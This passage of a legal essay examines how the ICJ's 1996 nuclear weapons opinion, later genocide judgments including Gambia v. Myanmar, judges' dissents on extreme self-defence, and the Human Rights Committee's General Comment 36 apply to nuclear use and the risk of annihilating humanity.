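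As the Court reported it, that inference is weak. To say that someone "omitted to take account of the well-known effects" is to accuse them of recklessness, and a person who never thought about a result can't have been aiming at it. The states could have argued more convincingly that no government could use such a weapon without knowing what it would do, and that a government which knows it will destroy a large part of a people, and goes ahead, intends to do so. They would then be alleging knowledge rather than recklessness, but still not purpose, meaning that the attacker wants the group destroyed, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else.

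### What paragraph 26 refuses and what it leaves open

The Court replied that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant if using nuclear weapons did entail the required intent "towards a group as such". It added that one could conclude this only after taking account of "the circumstances specific to each case".

The Court's reply rules out a general finding that using nuclear weapons is genocide. It also means that the number of deaths cannot settle the matter, and that the weapons' well-known effects do not prove intent in every case. The Court did not say that a nuclear attack could never be genocide or that the weapons' effects are irrelevant as evidence, and it did not dispute the claim that the prohibition of genocide belongs to customary law. It gave no guidance on how to prove intent, or on whether knowing that a group will perish could ever be enough.

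The case-by-case approach can also apply before an attack. A state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use, so a government that announced it would wipe out a particular people with nuclear weapons would be making an unlawful threat, whether or not deterrence in general is lawful.

In paragraph 26, the Court also treated genocide differently from the right to life, because it did not refer the question to the law of armed conflict. In its 2026 judgment on Myanmar, the Court confirmed that a killing can be a genocidal act even if that law would have allowed it. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Marko Milanovic welcomes this clarification and adds that compliance with the law of armed conflict may still matter as evidence of intent. A nuclear power therefore could not defeat a charge of genocide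 merely by showing that its target was legitimate.

### Weeramantry and Koroma

The judges' formal answer does not mention genocide, so they did not vote on paragraph 26, and it is impossible to count how many agreed with it. Two of the three judges who thought nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances criticised the paragraph in their dissents.

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka gave genocide as one of seven objections to using nuclear weapons even in self-defence. He argued that a single bomb on a city could kill more than a million people and that a full exchange could kill a billion, many of them in the attacker's own country, which he considered plainly genocide. He acknowledged the objection that the words "as such" require the attacker to target the group as a group. He answered that a weapon able to kill hundreds of thousands or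 millions of people at once does target the national group of the state at which it is aimed.

Weeramantry's reasoning works best for attacks on cities. A government that destroyed all of a small country's cities would struggle to deny that it was attacking the nation itself. The reasoning is weaker for smaller or more remote attacks, such as Britain's example of warships on the high seas. It also depends heavily on scale. If killing a large part of a population were enough to show that the attacker was targeting the group, much of the conventional bombing of cities in the Second World War would be genocide too, and the requirement of specific intent would add little to the definition.

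Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone objected mainly that, under the Court's approach, a state could kill thousands or millions of civilians without committing genocide if it had shown no intention of killing so many. He thought that wiping out a whole population could amount to genocide if the attacker could have foreseen it, and that saying so might help to deter states from using nuclear weapons.

Koroma was right that a state should not escape responsibility merely by keeping quiet about its aims, but the Court's approach lets judges infer intent from what a state does. Foreseeability is a much lower standard than the intent Article II requires, because people foresee many results they don't want. A court that adopted it would be changing the definition of genocide, and the hope of deterring nuclear attacks is a reason for states to amend the Convention rather than for judges to read it differently.

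### How the Court later said states' intent must be proved

In 1996 the Court had never decided a case about whether a state had committed genocide. It has since decided three, and the standard it developed in them is much harder to meet than the one assumed in the argument reported in paragraph 26.

In the first case, decided in 2007, Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia. The Court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army, the Army of Republika Srpska, had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to cooperate with the international tribunal prosecuting the perpetrators, but not for the perpetrators' conduct. In the second case, decided in 2015, Croatia and Serbia accused each other of genocide. The Court found that both sides had committed serious crimes, but it dismissed both claims because the specific intent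 had not been proved for either. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarises both outcomes.

Under these judgments, the evidence of genocide must be "fully conclusive". Unless there is convincing proof of a general plan to destroy the group, a court may infer the intent from a pattern of conduct only if it is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". According to The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent to destroy*, the judgments also settled that the aim must be the group's physical or biological destruction. A nuclear attack would easily meet that last requirement, since killing people is physical destruction, but the rule on inference is a serious obstacle to the argument.

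An attacker that uses a nuclear weapon usually has an aim other than destroying a group, such as destroying missiles, stopping an invasion or forcing a surrender. If such an aim reasonably explains the evidence on its own, genocidal intent cannot be inferred. Knowing that the weapon's effects would be terrible does not rule out these explanations, because an attacker with a purely military aim would know it too. Under the later standard, the argument made in 1996 would therefore fail as a claim about nuclear weapons in general. It could succeed only with further evidence about a particular attack.

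In the third case, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court found by nine votes to six that the evidence met this standard. A few months earlier, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) had said that finding a state responsible for committing genocide would mark a "genuine jurisprudential rupture". Milanovic thinks the judges kept the high standard of proof and the strict test for inferring genocidal intent, and did not redefine that intent, though he detects a little loosening.

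The judgment clarified that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the state's only intent. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. The Court accepted that insurgents had attacked Myanmar's security forces, but found that these attacks could not explain the operations that followed. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the majority also thought the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what a wish to punish the population could explain.

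The judges looked at the evidence as a whole. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) lists the main factors as the general context, the selective targeting of the Rohingya, acts such as sexual violence and attacks on children that struck at the foundations of the group, and the systematic nature of the conduct. The context included years of discrimination and hate speech organised by the army. Akin explains that conduct that is not itself a genocidal act, such as driving people from their homes, could still help show the purpose behind the killings.

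The case shows that the death toll does little to determine whether killing is genocide. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths to be supported by the evidence. That is a little over one per cent of the Rohingya population of northern Rakhine State before the operations, which the article puts at about 815,000. A single nuclear weapon could kill far more people, and a far larger share of a population, without being an act of genocide.

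The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unsigned guide to the judgment and the joint dissent, reports that the judges thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the forces' conduct. They believed the majority had weakened the test by relying on the accumulated context. Milanovic partly agrees, since the majority treated the evidence more flexibly than the Court had before, but he considers its approach legitimate on the whole. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) argue that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Convention.

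This flexibility may help the 1996 argument somewhat. Myanmar had denied investigators access, and Akin reports that the Court therefore allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Nuclear target lists and launch orders are among a government's most closely guarded documents, so the Court might treat a nuclear power that refused to produce them the same way. But this would help only so far, because much of the case against Myanmar rested on evidence that its forces had attacked Rohingya villages and spared others. A nuclear weapon's known effects would give a court no evidence of that kind.

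### Two strikes with the same death toll

An invented example shows how the test would work. Suppose that a state launches a nuclear strike against its neighbour and 200,000 people die.

In one version, the attacker aims at missile fields in a thinly populated region. The bombs destroy the missiles, and fallout kills the inhabitants of towns downwind. The attacker's planners had estimated the deaths in advance but went ahead because they believed the neighbour was about to launch.

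In the other version, the attacker aims at towns where most people belong to one national minority. The towns contain no important military targets, and the attacker leaves a nearby airbase alone. For years the attacker's leaders have said on television that this minority has no right to exist. After the strike, the attacker's troops stop survivors from reaching hospitals.

The acts are the same in law, since both strikes kill members of a national group and injure many more. Both attackers also knew equally well what would happen. But if everyone had left the towns downwind of the missile fields the day before, the first attacker could still have achieved its aim, and its planners might have been relieved. If the minority had left the towns before the second strike, the second attacker would have failed, because its purpose, unlike the first attacker's, was to kill the people there.

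A court would reach the same result from the evidence. Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation, and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. The choice of target is good evidence that the first strike was meant to destroy the missiles, and that aim fully explains the strike without any intent to destroy a group. No military aim explains the attack on the towns. The targeting, the speeches and the treatment of survivors also match the indicators that The Gambia took from the Croatian case. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, lists these as scale, nature, gravity and specific targeting of the group.

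The strike on the missile fields may still be illegal. It would violate humanitarian law if the expected civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military advantage. A preventive attack on a neighbour that was not in fact about to launch would also probably violate the UN Charter.

The result would be less clear if the attacker had a genuine reason to destroy the missiles but chose bombs that produce far more fallout than the job requires, and waited for a day when the wind was blowing towards the minority's towns. Since the Myanmar judgment, the military aim would not protect the attacker, who could intend to destroy both the missiles and the minority. A court would have to decide whether anything other than a wish to destroy the minority could reasonably explain the choice of bombs and weather.

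A retaliatory attack on an enemy's cities is probably the hardest case, and it matters most because nuclear deterrence has often relied on the threat of one. Unlike the planners of the missile strike, the attacker would be killing the enemy's people on purpose. But it could say that it was punishing the enemy government or trying to stop further attacks. The six dissenters in the Myanmar case would presumably take that explanation seriously, since they accepted collective punishment as a reasonable explanation there. The majority might ask whether the attack's scale went beyond punishment. If the attacker kept bombing until no city was left, Weeramantry's claim that it was targeting the nation would be persuasive.

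### Why killing everyone fits the definition badly

Using the weapons that worried the Court most, those that could "destroy all civilization", fits the definition of genocide least well. A government that released so much radiation or soot that people died all over the world would destroy national, ethnic and religious groups everywhere, but it would not have singled any of them out. Its own citizens would be among the dead, and nobody's nationality or religion would have affected whether they were killed.

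The Court's judgment in the Bosnian case further weakens the argument. Bosnia had at one point described the victims as the "non-Serb" population. The judges said that a protected group must have a positive identity, and that people cannot form such a group merely by lacking some other identity. The human species has a positive identity, but it is not a national, ethnic, racial or religious one, so the species is not among the groups the Convention protects.

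One possible reply is that whoever sets out to kill every human being must also set out to kill every Japanese person and every Catholic, so the intent to destroy each group is part of the larger plan. This is a reasonable argument about someone who really wants humanity to die out, and a court might be tempted by it, since it would be strange if a person could avoid the charge of genocide by killing more people. But accepting it would mean giving almost no meaning to the words "as such". The argument also does not apply to the more likely ways of causing such a disaster, in which a government miscalculates or takes an enormous risk for some other purpose. The same difficulty would arise if an AI system killed people without regard to who they were.

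The category of crimes against humanity fits indiscriminate killing better than genocide does. It covers widespread or systematic attacks on any civilian population, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the attacker intended to destroy a group. General Assembly resolutions used this term for nuclear weapons, and Weeramantry noted that the Nuremberg tribunal had treated the extermination of civilians as a crime against humanity. Martin traces the difference between the two crimes to the 1940s, when Raphael Lemkin developed the idea of genocide to protect groups, while Hersch Lauterpacht promoted crimes against humanity to protect individuals.

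States nevertheless have a practical reason to plead genocide. The Genocide Convention lets them take disputes to the Court, whereas a convention on crimes against humanity is still being developed. A state that survived an indiscriminate nuclear attack might therefore be able to accuse the attacker of genocide before the Court, but not of crimes against humanity. It would then have to prove that the attacker had singled out a group.

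## Whether a state may endanger humanity to save itself

The law on genocide would not prohibit a government from risking everyone's life for some other purpose, such as saving itself from conquest. The legality of doing so would depend on the rules on the use of force and armed conflict. In paragraph 105(2)(E), the Court found the threat or use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but said it "cannot conclude definitively" whether this is so when the "very survival" of a state is at stake.

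### What the exception rests on

In paragraphs 96 and 97 the International Court of Justice relied on states' right to survival, the policy of deterrence, and the conditions nuclear powers had attached to their promises not to use nuclear weapons. None of these is an exception to humanitarian law. The policy and the conditions show that some governments wanted to keep the option of nuclear use, not that they had a right to it. The right to survival explains why a state may fight back, but the Court had already said in paragraph 42 that even proportionate self-defence must comply with humanitarian law. The Court did not explain why a state close to destruction might be exempt from rules it had called "intransgressible".

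The Court also did not define survival. A state can disappear while nearly all its people live, as Czechoslovakia did when it split in two in 1993, so a government might invoke the exception to resist annexation as well as mass killing. Paragraph 97 refers to a state whose own survival is at stake, while the formal answer refers to the survival of "a State", which could be an ally. The Court did not comment on this difference, which matters to every country that relies on another's nuclear weapons.

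### Seven votes against, from opposite directions

The seven judges who voted against 105(2)(E) could not have agreed on a replacement. Weeramantry, Koroma and Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana thought the use of nuclear weapons always unlawful. Gilbert Guillaume of France and Stephen Schwebel of the United States thought some uses could be lawful. Rosalyn Higgins of Britain objected that the Court had neither shown its reasoning nor given an answer. Shigeru Oda of Japan considered the request a political attempt to promote disarmament and thought the Court should have refused it. He took the hedged wording as proof that he was right.

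IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians that campaigns against nuclear weapons, leaves out Oda and counts only Schwebel, Guillaume and Higgins as rejecting general illegality. Even this count probably exaggerates the disagreement. In the International Court of Justice's summary of the individual opinions, Schwebel calls the finding of general illegality "not unreasonable", and Guillaume accepts that states can lawfully use nuclear weapons of mass destruction only in extreme cases.

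The votes are a poor guide to what the judges thought about those extreme cases. Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany voted for 105(2)(E) but would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort, much as Guillaume would. President Mohammed Bedjaoui and Raymond Ranjeva of Madagascar also voted for it, but their views were much closer to those of the three judges who wanted a complete prohibition. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, a journal article on the opinion, recommends separating what all fourteen judges agreed on from the narrow majority vote, which may make the law look more uncertain than it is.

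### The case for a last resort

Guillaume argued that no treaty or custom can take away the natural right of self-defence, so international law cannot deny a state nuclear weapons if they are its last means of survival. He thought the Court had implicitly accepted this. He also reasoned that if the law gives no guidance in the extreme case, states remain free to act as they think fit, and so deterrence is lawful too.

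This argument depends on the *Lotus* presumption, which the Court had declined to adopt. In his dissenting opinion, Shahabuddeen (1996) feared that others would read the Court's answer as Guillaume did. He recalled a story from Herodotus in which the Persian king Cambyses asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They found no law that allowed it, but found one that let the king do as he pleased.

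Guillaume's claim about self-defence also has a more basic weakness. Article 51 provides that nothing in the Charter shall impair the right of self-defence, but it does not mention the law of war. Shahabuddeen therefore distinguished the right to defend oneself from the means of doing it. If humanitarian law forbids a weapon, the right of self-defence never included it. He cited a US military tribunal at Nuremberg, which said in 1948 that states must obey the rules even if they lose a battle or a war as a result.

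Fleischhauer made a more moderate case. He treated humanitarian law and self-defence as equal in rank and thought a total ban would give humanitarian law complete priority over self-defence. He would have let a state use nuclear weapons as a last resort against a nuclear, biological or chemical attack, or any other attack that threatened its existence. Its response would still have to be proportionate, so he considered the margin for lawful use extremely narrow.

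This compromise conflicts with the purpose of humanitarian law, which is to limit what states do while they are fighting, including in self-defence. If self-defence could outweigh that law whenever the danger was great enough, people would lose its protection when they most needed it. Shahabuddeen added that necessity and proportionality would already confine lawful nuclear use to a state's extreme peril, so that is the main case in which nuclear powers claim a right to it. Lifting humanitarian law in that case would amount to saying that it does not apply to nuclear weapons at all, a view those powers had themselves given up.

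The *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* relies on what states had done rather than on the logic of self-defence. It describes a "titanic tension between State practice and legal principle" and warns against confusing "the international law we have with the international law we need". Schwebel thought fifty years of practice supported the legality of nuclear threats or use in certain circumstances. His example was the Gulf War, when Iraq may have held back its chemical and biological weapons because it believed that the United States was threatening a nuclear response. He called that threat "not only eminently lawful but intensely desirable". But no one thought the survival of the United States was at stake, so the example shows at most that some threats are useful and does not help to define a right that arises only when a state may perish.

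### Higgins and the refusal to decide

Higgins described the second half of 105(2)(E) as a *non liquet*, a finding that the law is unclear. She wrote that a court must "show the steps by which it reaches its conclusions" and that the Court had not done so even for its general finding of illegality. She added that the Court was "declining to answer a question that was in fact never put to it".

Higgins's complaint that the Court skipped steps is hard to answer. The Court stated the humanitarian rules and then called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with them, without applying each rule to a described use. Her objection that the General Assembly had not asked about extreme self-defence is less convincing, because the Assembly asked about "any circumstance", which includes extreme self-defence. Shahabuddeen thought this was the main thing the Assembly wanted to know about.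 The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* calls the Court's finding on extreme self-defence "unsustainable" in existing law. It also objects that the finding would let the states most inclined to use nuclear weapons judge whether they could.

Several judges denied that the law contained a gap. Shahabuddeen pointed out that if no rule existed, nuclear use would be lawful under the *Lotus* presumption and unlawful if states need authorisation. The argument is sound, but someone must still choose between the two principles. Shahabuddeen was willing to do so, at least for acts that could end civilization, but the majority was not.

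Vladlen Vereshchetin of Russia, who voted for 105(2)(E), defended the majority. He argued that when the Court gives advice, it states the law as it finds it and may not repair it, so nobody should blame the judges for indecision when the law is inconclusive. Bedjaoui thought that admitting the uncertainty would at least encourage states to remove it. He insisted that nobody should take the admission as a step towards recognising nuclear weapons as lawful.

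The Court may have been uncertain because it lacked facts, rather than because the law left the question open. It gave two reasons for its uncertainty, the state of the law and the "elements of fact at its disposal", and never said which was decisive. If the problem was mainly a lack of facts about small nuclear weapons and escalation, a court with evidence about a particular strike might be able to decide, but more evidence would not help if the problem was the law.

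### Can a state have a right to end humanity?

Shahabuddeen began with the conflict the majority had left unresolved, between a state's "imperative need" to defend itself and its "no less imperative need" not to endanger the human species in doing so. He asked which should give way if the two could not be reconciled.

His answer starts from what law is for. Quoting the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun, he argued that the ultimate purpose of a legal system is to preserve the human species and civilization. States drafted the UN Charter to protect "succeeding generations", and so assumed that there would be some. "A world without people is a world without States", he wrote, and without states there would be no one to hold international rights or duties. He then offered four ways in which the Court could have denied any right to annihilate mankind:

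1. An act that could kill everyone would also destroy neutral states. A state cannot call that self-defence, so Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits it.
2. The Charter's drafters assumed that civilization would continue, so the Charter implicitly prohibits an act that would defeat this assumption.
3. Sovereignty exists only among a number of coexisting states. It therefore cannot include a power to wipe them all out, even if no rule prohibits this.
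4. The *Lotus* judges were deciding a case about a collision at sea and did not have the end of the world in mind. Their presumption does not extend to such acts, for which a state needs an authorisation that does not exist.

The first argument is probably the strongest, since it uses an accepted rule and needs no new theory of sovereignty. Critics could object that a state that destroys its neighbours through fallout or escalation has not aimed force at them. The fourth would be the most useful to opponents of dangerous technology because it reverses the burden of proof, but it conflicts with the Court's statement in paragraph 52 that no weapon needs specific authorisation. Shahabuddeen would presumably reply that the Court was wrong to treat a weapon of this power like any other.

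Other judges reached similar conclusions. Weeramantry argued that no credible legal system could contain a rule allowing the destruction of the civilization it belonged to. He wrote that such a rule might suit a suicide club, but not international law. Koroma wrote that massive use of nuclear weapons could lead to "the annihilation of the human race". Bedjaoui described humanity as living under "a kind of suspended sentence", and thought that even a state in extreme danger must obey the basic rules of humanitarian law. According to the Court's summary, he considered it very rash to rank, without hesitation, a state's survival above humanity's.

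Schwebel, on the permissive side, also could not accept that it would be lawful to use nuclear weapons on a scale that would, or could, kill many millions and make much or all of the earth uninhabitable. At least five of the fourteen judges, from both sides of the vote, therefore rejected a right to cause a catastrophe of that size. Their view is not a holding of the Court, but no judge defended the opposite view.

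Judges Shahabuddeen and Schwebel disagreed about which uses of nuclear weapons endanger humanity. Shahabuddeen wrote that "the operative consideration is the risk of annihilation". He argued that every use carries this risk, even an attack on a lone submarine, because the other side may respond and the exchange may grow. Schwebel judged each use by its scale.

Shahabuddeen's evidence came largely from statements by governments and UN bodies. In 1978 a special session of the General Assembly agreed by consensus that mankind faced an "unprecedented threat of self-extinction" from nuclear arsenals. He also cited a 1983 estimate by Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar that the world's arsenals equalled 16 billion tons of TNT, more than 5,000 times the amount used in the Second World War, and could kill everyone ten times over. This estimate of explosive power does not establish that a real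 war would reach everyone, and still less that using one small weapon would start such a war.

These statements also mattered to him because, in his view, the law depends both on whether a weapon can annihilate mankind and on whether the evidence shows that "the international community considers that it can". He found such evidence for nuclear weapons but not for biological or chemical ones. A lawyer applying his reasoning to AI would therefore have to show that states generally accept the danger as real, and a forecast by scientists would not be enough.

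### Putting numbers on the risk

A strike certain to kill everyone is an easy case. It could not save the state that launched it, because that state's own people would die too, so it would fail the requirement that self-defence be necessary. Launching it in revenge, or because the government had nothing left to lose, would not be self-defence.

A strike that only risks ending humanity is a harder case, because it may well save the state. Suppose an invader is about to kill all 10 million people in a small country. A nuclear strike would certainly stop the invasion, but it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills all 8 billion people on earth. The expected death toll is 1 per cent of 8 billion, or 80 million, which is eight times the number of people the strike would save. The two figures would be equal if the chance of global war were one in 800.

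The example favors the threatened state, because conquerors rarely kill everyone and a strike may not work. If the invader would kill a tenth of the population and the strike had an even chance of preventing this, the strike would save an expected 500,000 lives, and the greatest acceptable risk would fall to one in 16,000. The Court's concern for future generations suggests also counting the people who would never be born if humanity ended, which would lower the acceptable risk much further.

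If the invasion already carried some risk of global war, only the additional risk from the strike should count, which favours the state. A strike that raised that risk from 0.95 to 1 per cent would add 4 million expected deaths, fewer than the 10 million it would prevent. Comparing expected deaths would also allow populous states to take greater risks. On the same assumptions, a state of 330 million people could accept a risk of about 4 per cent. That fits badly with a legal system in which all states are equal, which is one reason to doubt that expected deaths could be the whole test.

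No rule requires a government to calculate expected deaths, but a lawyer could use such a calculation to argue that a strike was disproportionate. Some states made a version of this argument to the Court without numbers, and the Court declined to quantify the risk (paragraph 43).

This leaves the estimate to a government with a strong reason to set it too low. In the example, 799 out of every 800 people exposed to the risk live in other countries and have no say in the decision. Shahabuddeen made a related point about customary law, writing that when a weapon could annihilate mankind, the states specially affected include those that do not own it, because every state has an equal right to exist.

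Shahabuddeen's own test does not require a number for the risk, since he thought the risk was always high enough to make any use of nuclear weapons unacceptable to the international community. Taken strictly, a ban on every act that might lead to annihilation would also forbid a state to resist a nuclear power with conventional weapons, because that war could escalate too. He could reasonably answer that states have condemned nuclear use but not conventional self-defence. His argument would then depend mostly on the judgment of states and only a little on the existence of a risk.

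### The reply that deterrence prevents the catastrophe

Defenders of nuclear weapons can object that the example starts after deterrence has failed. The weapons are meant to prevent the invasion, and a rule against using them even as a last resort might invite it. Oda thought there was almost no chance that anyone would use the weapons, given deterrence and the nuclear powers' assurances.

A comparison of expected deaths can support this reply. Suppose a nuclear threat removes a 50 per cent chance of the invasion, which saves 5 million expected lives. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the state will have to carry out its threat, and a 1 per cent chance that doing so ends humanity, the threat causes 80,000 expected deaths, so deterrence is much safer. If the chance of having to carry out the threat is one in ten, expected deaths rise to 8 million and deterrence is more dangerous. The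 result depends on how often deterrence fails, which nobody knows.

Before the Court, some states credited deterrence with fifty years of peace among the nuclear powers. Others credited luck, and pointed to occasions when the weapons had nearly been used and to the wars fought elsewhere. Judge Shahabuddeen was prepared to assume that deterrence had worked. He thought the likely reason was that each nuclear power feared its own destruction, and added that such destruction would not stop at the frontiers of the states at war.

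Under paragraph 47, states cannot justify a threat to use nuclear weapons separately from the use itself. A government that relies on deterrence must therefore show that it could lawfully fire the weapons after deterrence had failed. By then the threat has brought no benefit, and the choice is again between 10 million people and a 1 per cent risk to everyone, as in the example.

A defender can reply that a government that admits it could never lawfully fire will not deter anyone. But an invader would probably worry less about whether a nuclear response was legal than about whether it might come, and a state can deter an attack by having the weapons even if the law forbids it to use them. Weeramantry rejected deterrence altogether. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, quotes his criticism of a global regime that "makes safety the result of terror".

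## General Comment 36: weapons of mass destruction and the right to life

The judges who debated extreme self-defence mostly weighed the survival of states, but the people a nuclear strike would kill also have rights. Article 6 of the Covenant gives every human being an inherent right to life and forbids taking it "arbitrarily". Some governments told the Court in 1995 that any use of nuclear weapons would violate this article. Others replied that the Covenant mentions neither war nor weapons and was never meant to regulate nuclear arms. The Court answered cautiously in paragraphs 24 and 25 of its opinion, and the Human Rights Committee took a much stricter position twenty-two years later.

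### How the Court tied the right to life to the law of war

The Court agreed that the Covenant protects people in wartime. Article 4 lets a government suspend (derogate from) some rights during a national emergency, but not the right to life, so the ban on arbitrary killing continues during hostilities. The Court added that the law of armed conflict then determines which killings are arbitrary. It does so as *lex specialis*, a more specific body of law that governs, or guides the reading of, a general one.

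Suppose a police marksman shoots a sleeping man because he belongs to a violent gang. The man threatened nobody at that moment, so the killing is arbitrary. A soldier who shoots a sleeping enemy soldier has generally acted lawfully, because the law of armed conflict allows combatants to attack each other. Article 6 applies to both killings, but different rules determine whether each one is arbitrary.

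For nuclear weapons, this made the right to life almost redundant. The Court said that nobody could deduce from the Covenant itself whether a death caused by a particular weapon in war was arbitrary. Article 6 could therefore prohibit only the nuclear attacks that humanitarian law already prohibited. The judges then found the law unclear in extreme self-defence, and the right to life could not resolve that uncertainty.

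The Court's formula covers only hostilities. If a weapon went off by accident in peacetime, or an AI system that nobody was using as a weapon killed people, the law of armed conflict would not apply and Article 6 would have its ordinary, stricter meaning.

### What the Committee claimed in 1984

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed nuclear weapons in 1984, twelve years before the Court did. In *CCPR General Comment No. 14*, it noted that governments from every region had voiced growing concern at the General Assembly about weapons of mass destruction, which threatened lives and used up money that could have met economic and social needs, particularly in developing countries. The Committee counted the design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life. It also warned that human or mechanical error could set the weapons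 off without a war.

Paragraph 6 of the Human Rights Committee's 1984 comment made its boldest claim, that making, testing, possessing, deploying or using nuclear weapons "should be prohibited and recognized as crimes against humanity". The words "should be" weaken the claim, since a body that thought the law already prohibited possession would have said so. The Court read the General Assembly's resolutions in much the same way, as evidence that states wanted a ban, not that they had one. Roger Clark, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in a paper published by the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy that the Human Rights Committee offered "suggestions" in 1984, in less emphatic language than it used in 2018. Even so, it condemned possession outright in 1984 and did not repeat that in 2018.

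### Dropping "prima facie"

The Committee began work on General Comment 36 with a half-day discussion on 14 July 2015. According to UN Geneva (2018), the Committee finished a first reading in July 2017 and started the second that October. It adopted the text at the session that ended on 2 November 2018, replacing its comments of 1982 and 1984.

The paragraph numbers changed during drafting, which can mislead anyone tracing a subject through the meeting records. The paragraphs on new weapons and weapons of mass destruction were numbered 13 and 14 in the July 2016 draft and were renumbered again later.

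| Subject | Number in the 2018 draft | Number in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| New and autonomous weapons | 12 | 65 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 13 | 66 |
| People outside a state's territory | 66 | 63 |
| Armed conflict | 67 | 64 |
| Aggression | 71 | 70 |

In July 2016 the draft described the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction as "prima facie" incompatible with respect for the right to life. The phrase means "at first sight", and lawyers use it for a conclusion that further facts may overturn. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3288th meeting* (2016), Mauro Politi of Italy objected that the phrase could imply that such weapons might be compatible with the right to life in particular circumstances. Sarah Cleveland of the United States and Photini Pazartzis of Greece also wanted it removed. Yuval Shany of Israel, who was preparing the text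 with Nigel Rodley of Britain, agreed at the same meeting to drop it.

### Whether to call it a crime

The members found it harder to agree on whether to call the weapons criminal. Lazhari Bouzid of Algeria did not want the new comment to be softer than the 1984 comment, and Olivier de Frouville of France said he would object to any retreat from it. Yadh Ben Achour of Tunisia argued that even the existence of weapons of mass destruction was contrary to Article 6 and a crime against humanity.

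Fabián Salvioli of Argentina, the chair, thought it unwise to declare possession a crime, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the nuclear powers it recognises to keep their weapons. Víctor Rodríguez Rescia of Costa Rica argued that whether an attack is a crime against humanity depends on how someone uses a weapon, since people can also commit massacres with conventional weapons. Yuji Iwasawa of Japan suggested treating chemical and biological weapons separately. Almost every state had joined the treaties banning them, so the Committee could condemn them firmly without making the same claim about nuclear weapons.

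Shany accepted that some uses of these weapons could be crimes against humanity, but not that every use was. He told the members that the Court had cited examples of nuclear use that would not be unlawful, such as an attack with no civilian casualties. That overstates the 1996 opinion. Britain had offered such examples, and the Court neither accepted nor rejected them. Shany made a stronger practical point, that members had to be flexible because the Committee adopts general comments by consensus.

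The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016) shows that the drafters softened the wording a week later. They replaced the statement that the threat or use of these weapons "would in principle constitute a crime" with one that it "may amount to a crime under international law". Rodríguez Rescia asked whether a mere threat could be a crime against humanity. Rodley doubted that the International Law Commission, which was then drafting articles on such crimes, would address the point, and proposed putting the word "threat" in square brackets to mark it as undecided. The final text includes the word without brackets.

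During the second reading, some members asked for stronger language. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018), a press summary of the 5 April meeting, reports that the Committee supported adding the acquisition, transfer and sale of weapons of mass destruction. Some members wanted to mention accidental use because the 1984 comment had done so. Iwasawa, by then the chair, warned his colleagues to describe existing law and not to introduce new obligations for states.

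### What governments objected to

According to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, several nuclear-armed states argued that the Covenant did not cover weapons of mass destruction. The Committee rejected this view. The Court's opinion supports the Committee on this narrow point, because the judges accepted that Article 6 applies in hostilities, including when states use nuclear weapons.

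The opinion was less helpful to the Committee on *lex specialis*. Canada and Britain said that humanitarian law was the special law for armed conflict and that the Committee should not impose human rights law on top of it. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018), Shany replied that the Committee read the 1996 opinion differently, since special rules on war did not make Article 6 inapplicable. Andreas Zimmermann of Germany pointed out that the Court had defined "arbitrary" by reference to humanitarian law, so he found it hard to imagine a killing in armed conflict that complied with humanitarian law but was still arbitrary.

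Shany answered him by pointing to the law on when a state may resort to force. A soldier in an invading army who kills an enemy soldier may obey every rule of humanitarian law, but the invasion is still illegal. The Committee built this into the final text. Under paragraph 64, lethal force is in general not arbitrary if it is consistent with humanitarian law "and other applicable international law norms". Under paragraph 70, a state that commits aggression automatically violates Article 6 if people die as a result. An aggressor that used a nuclear weapon against a single warship would therefore violate the right to life even if no civilians were nearby. Paragraph 25 of the Court's opinion does not clearly lead to that result.

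According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018), four governments criticised the paragraphs on war and aggression. Britain and the United States thought the Committee was exceeding its mandate, and the United States added that the subject belonged to the Security Council. Canada asked the Committee to delete the paragraphs. France accepted that the Committee could discuss aggression but complained that the draft left out self-defence. The Committee kept the paragraphs, though Shany conceded that the law on the use of force was more specific than the Covenant, which only complemented it.

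### Paragraph 66, clause by clause

Paragraph 66 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* packs about a dozen claims into three sentences.

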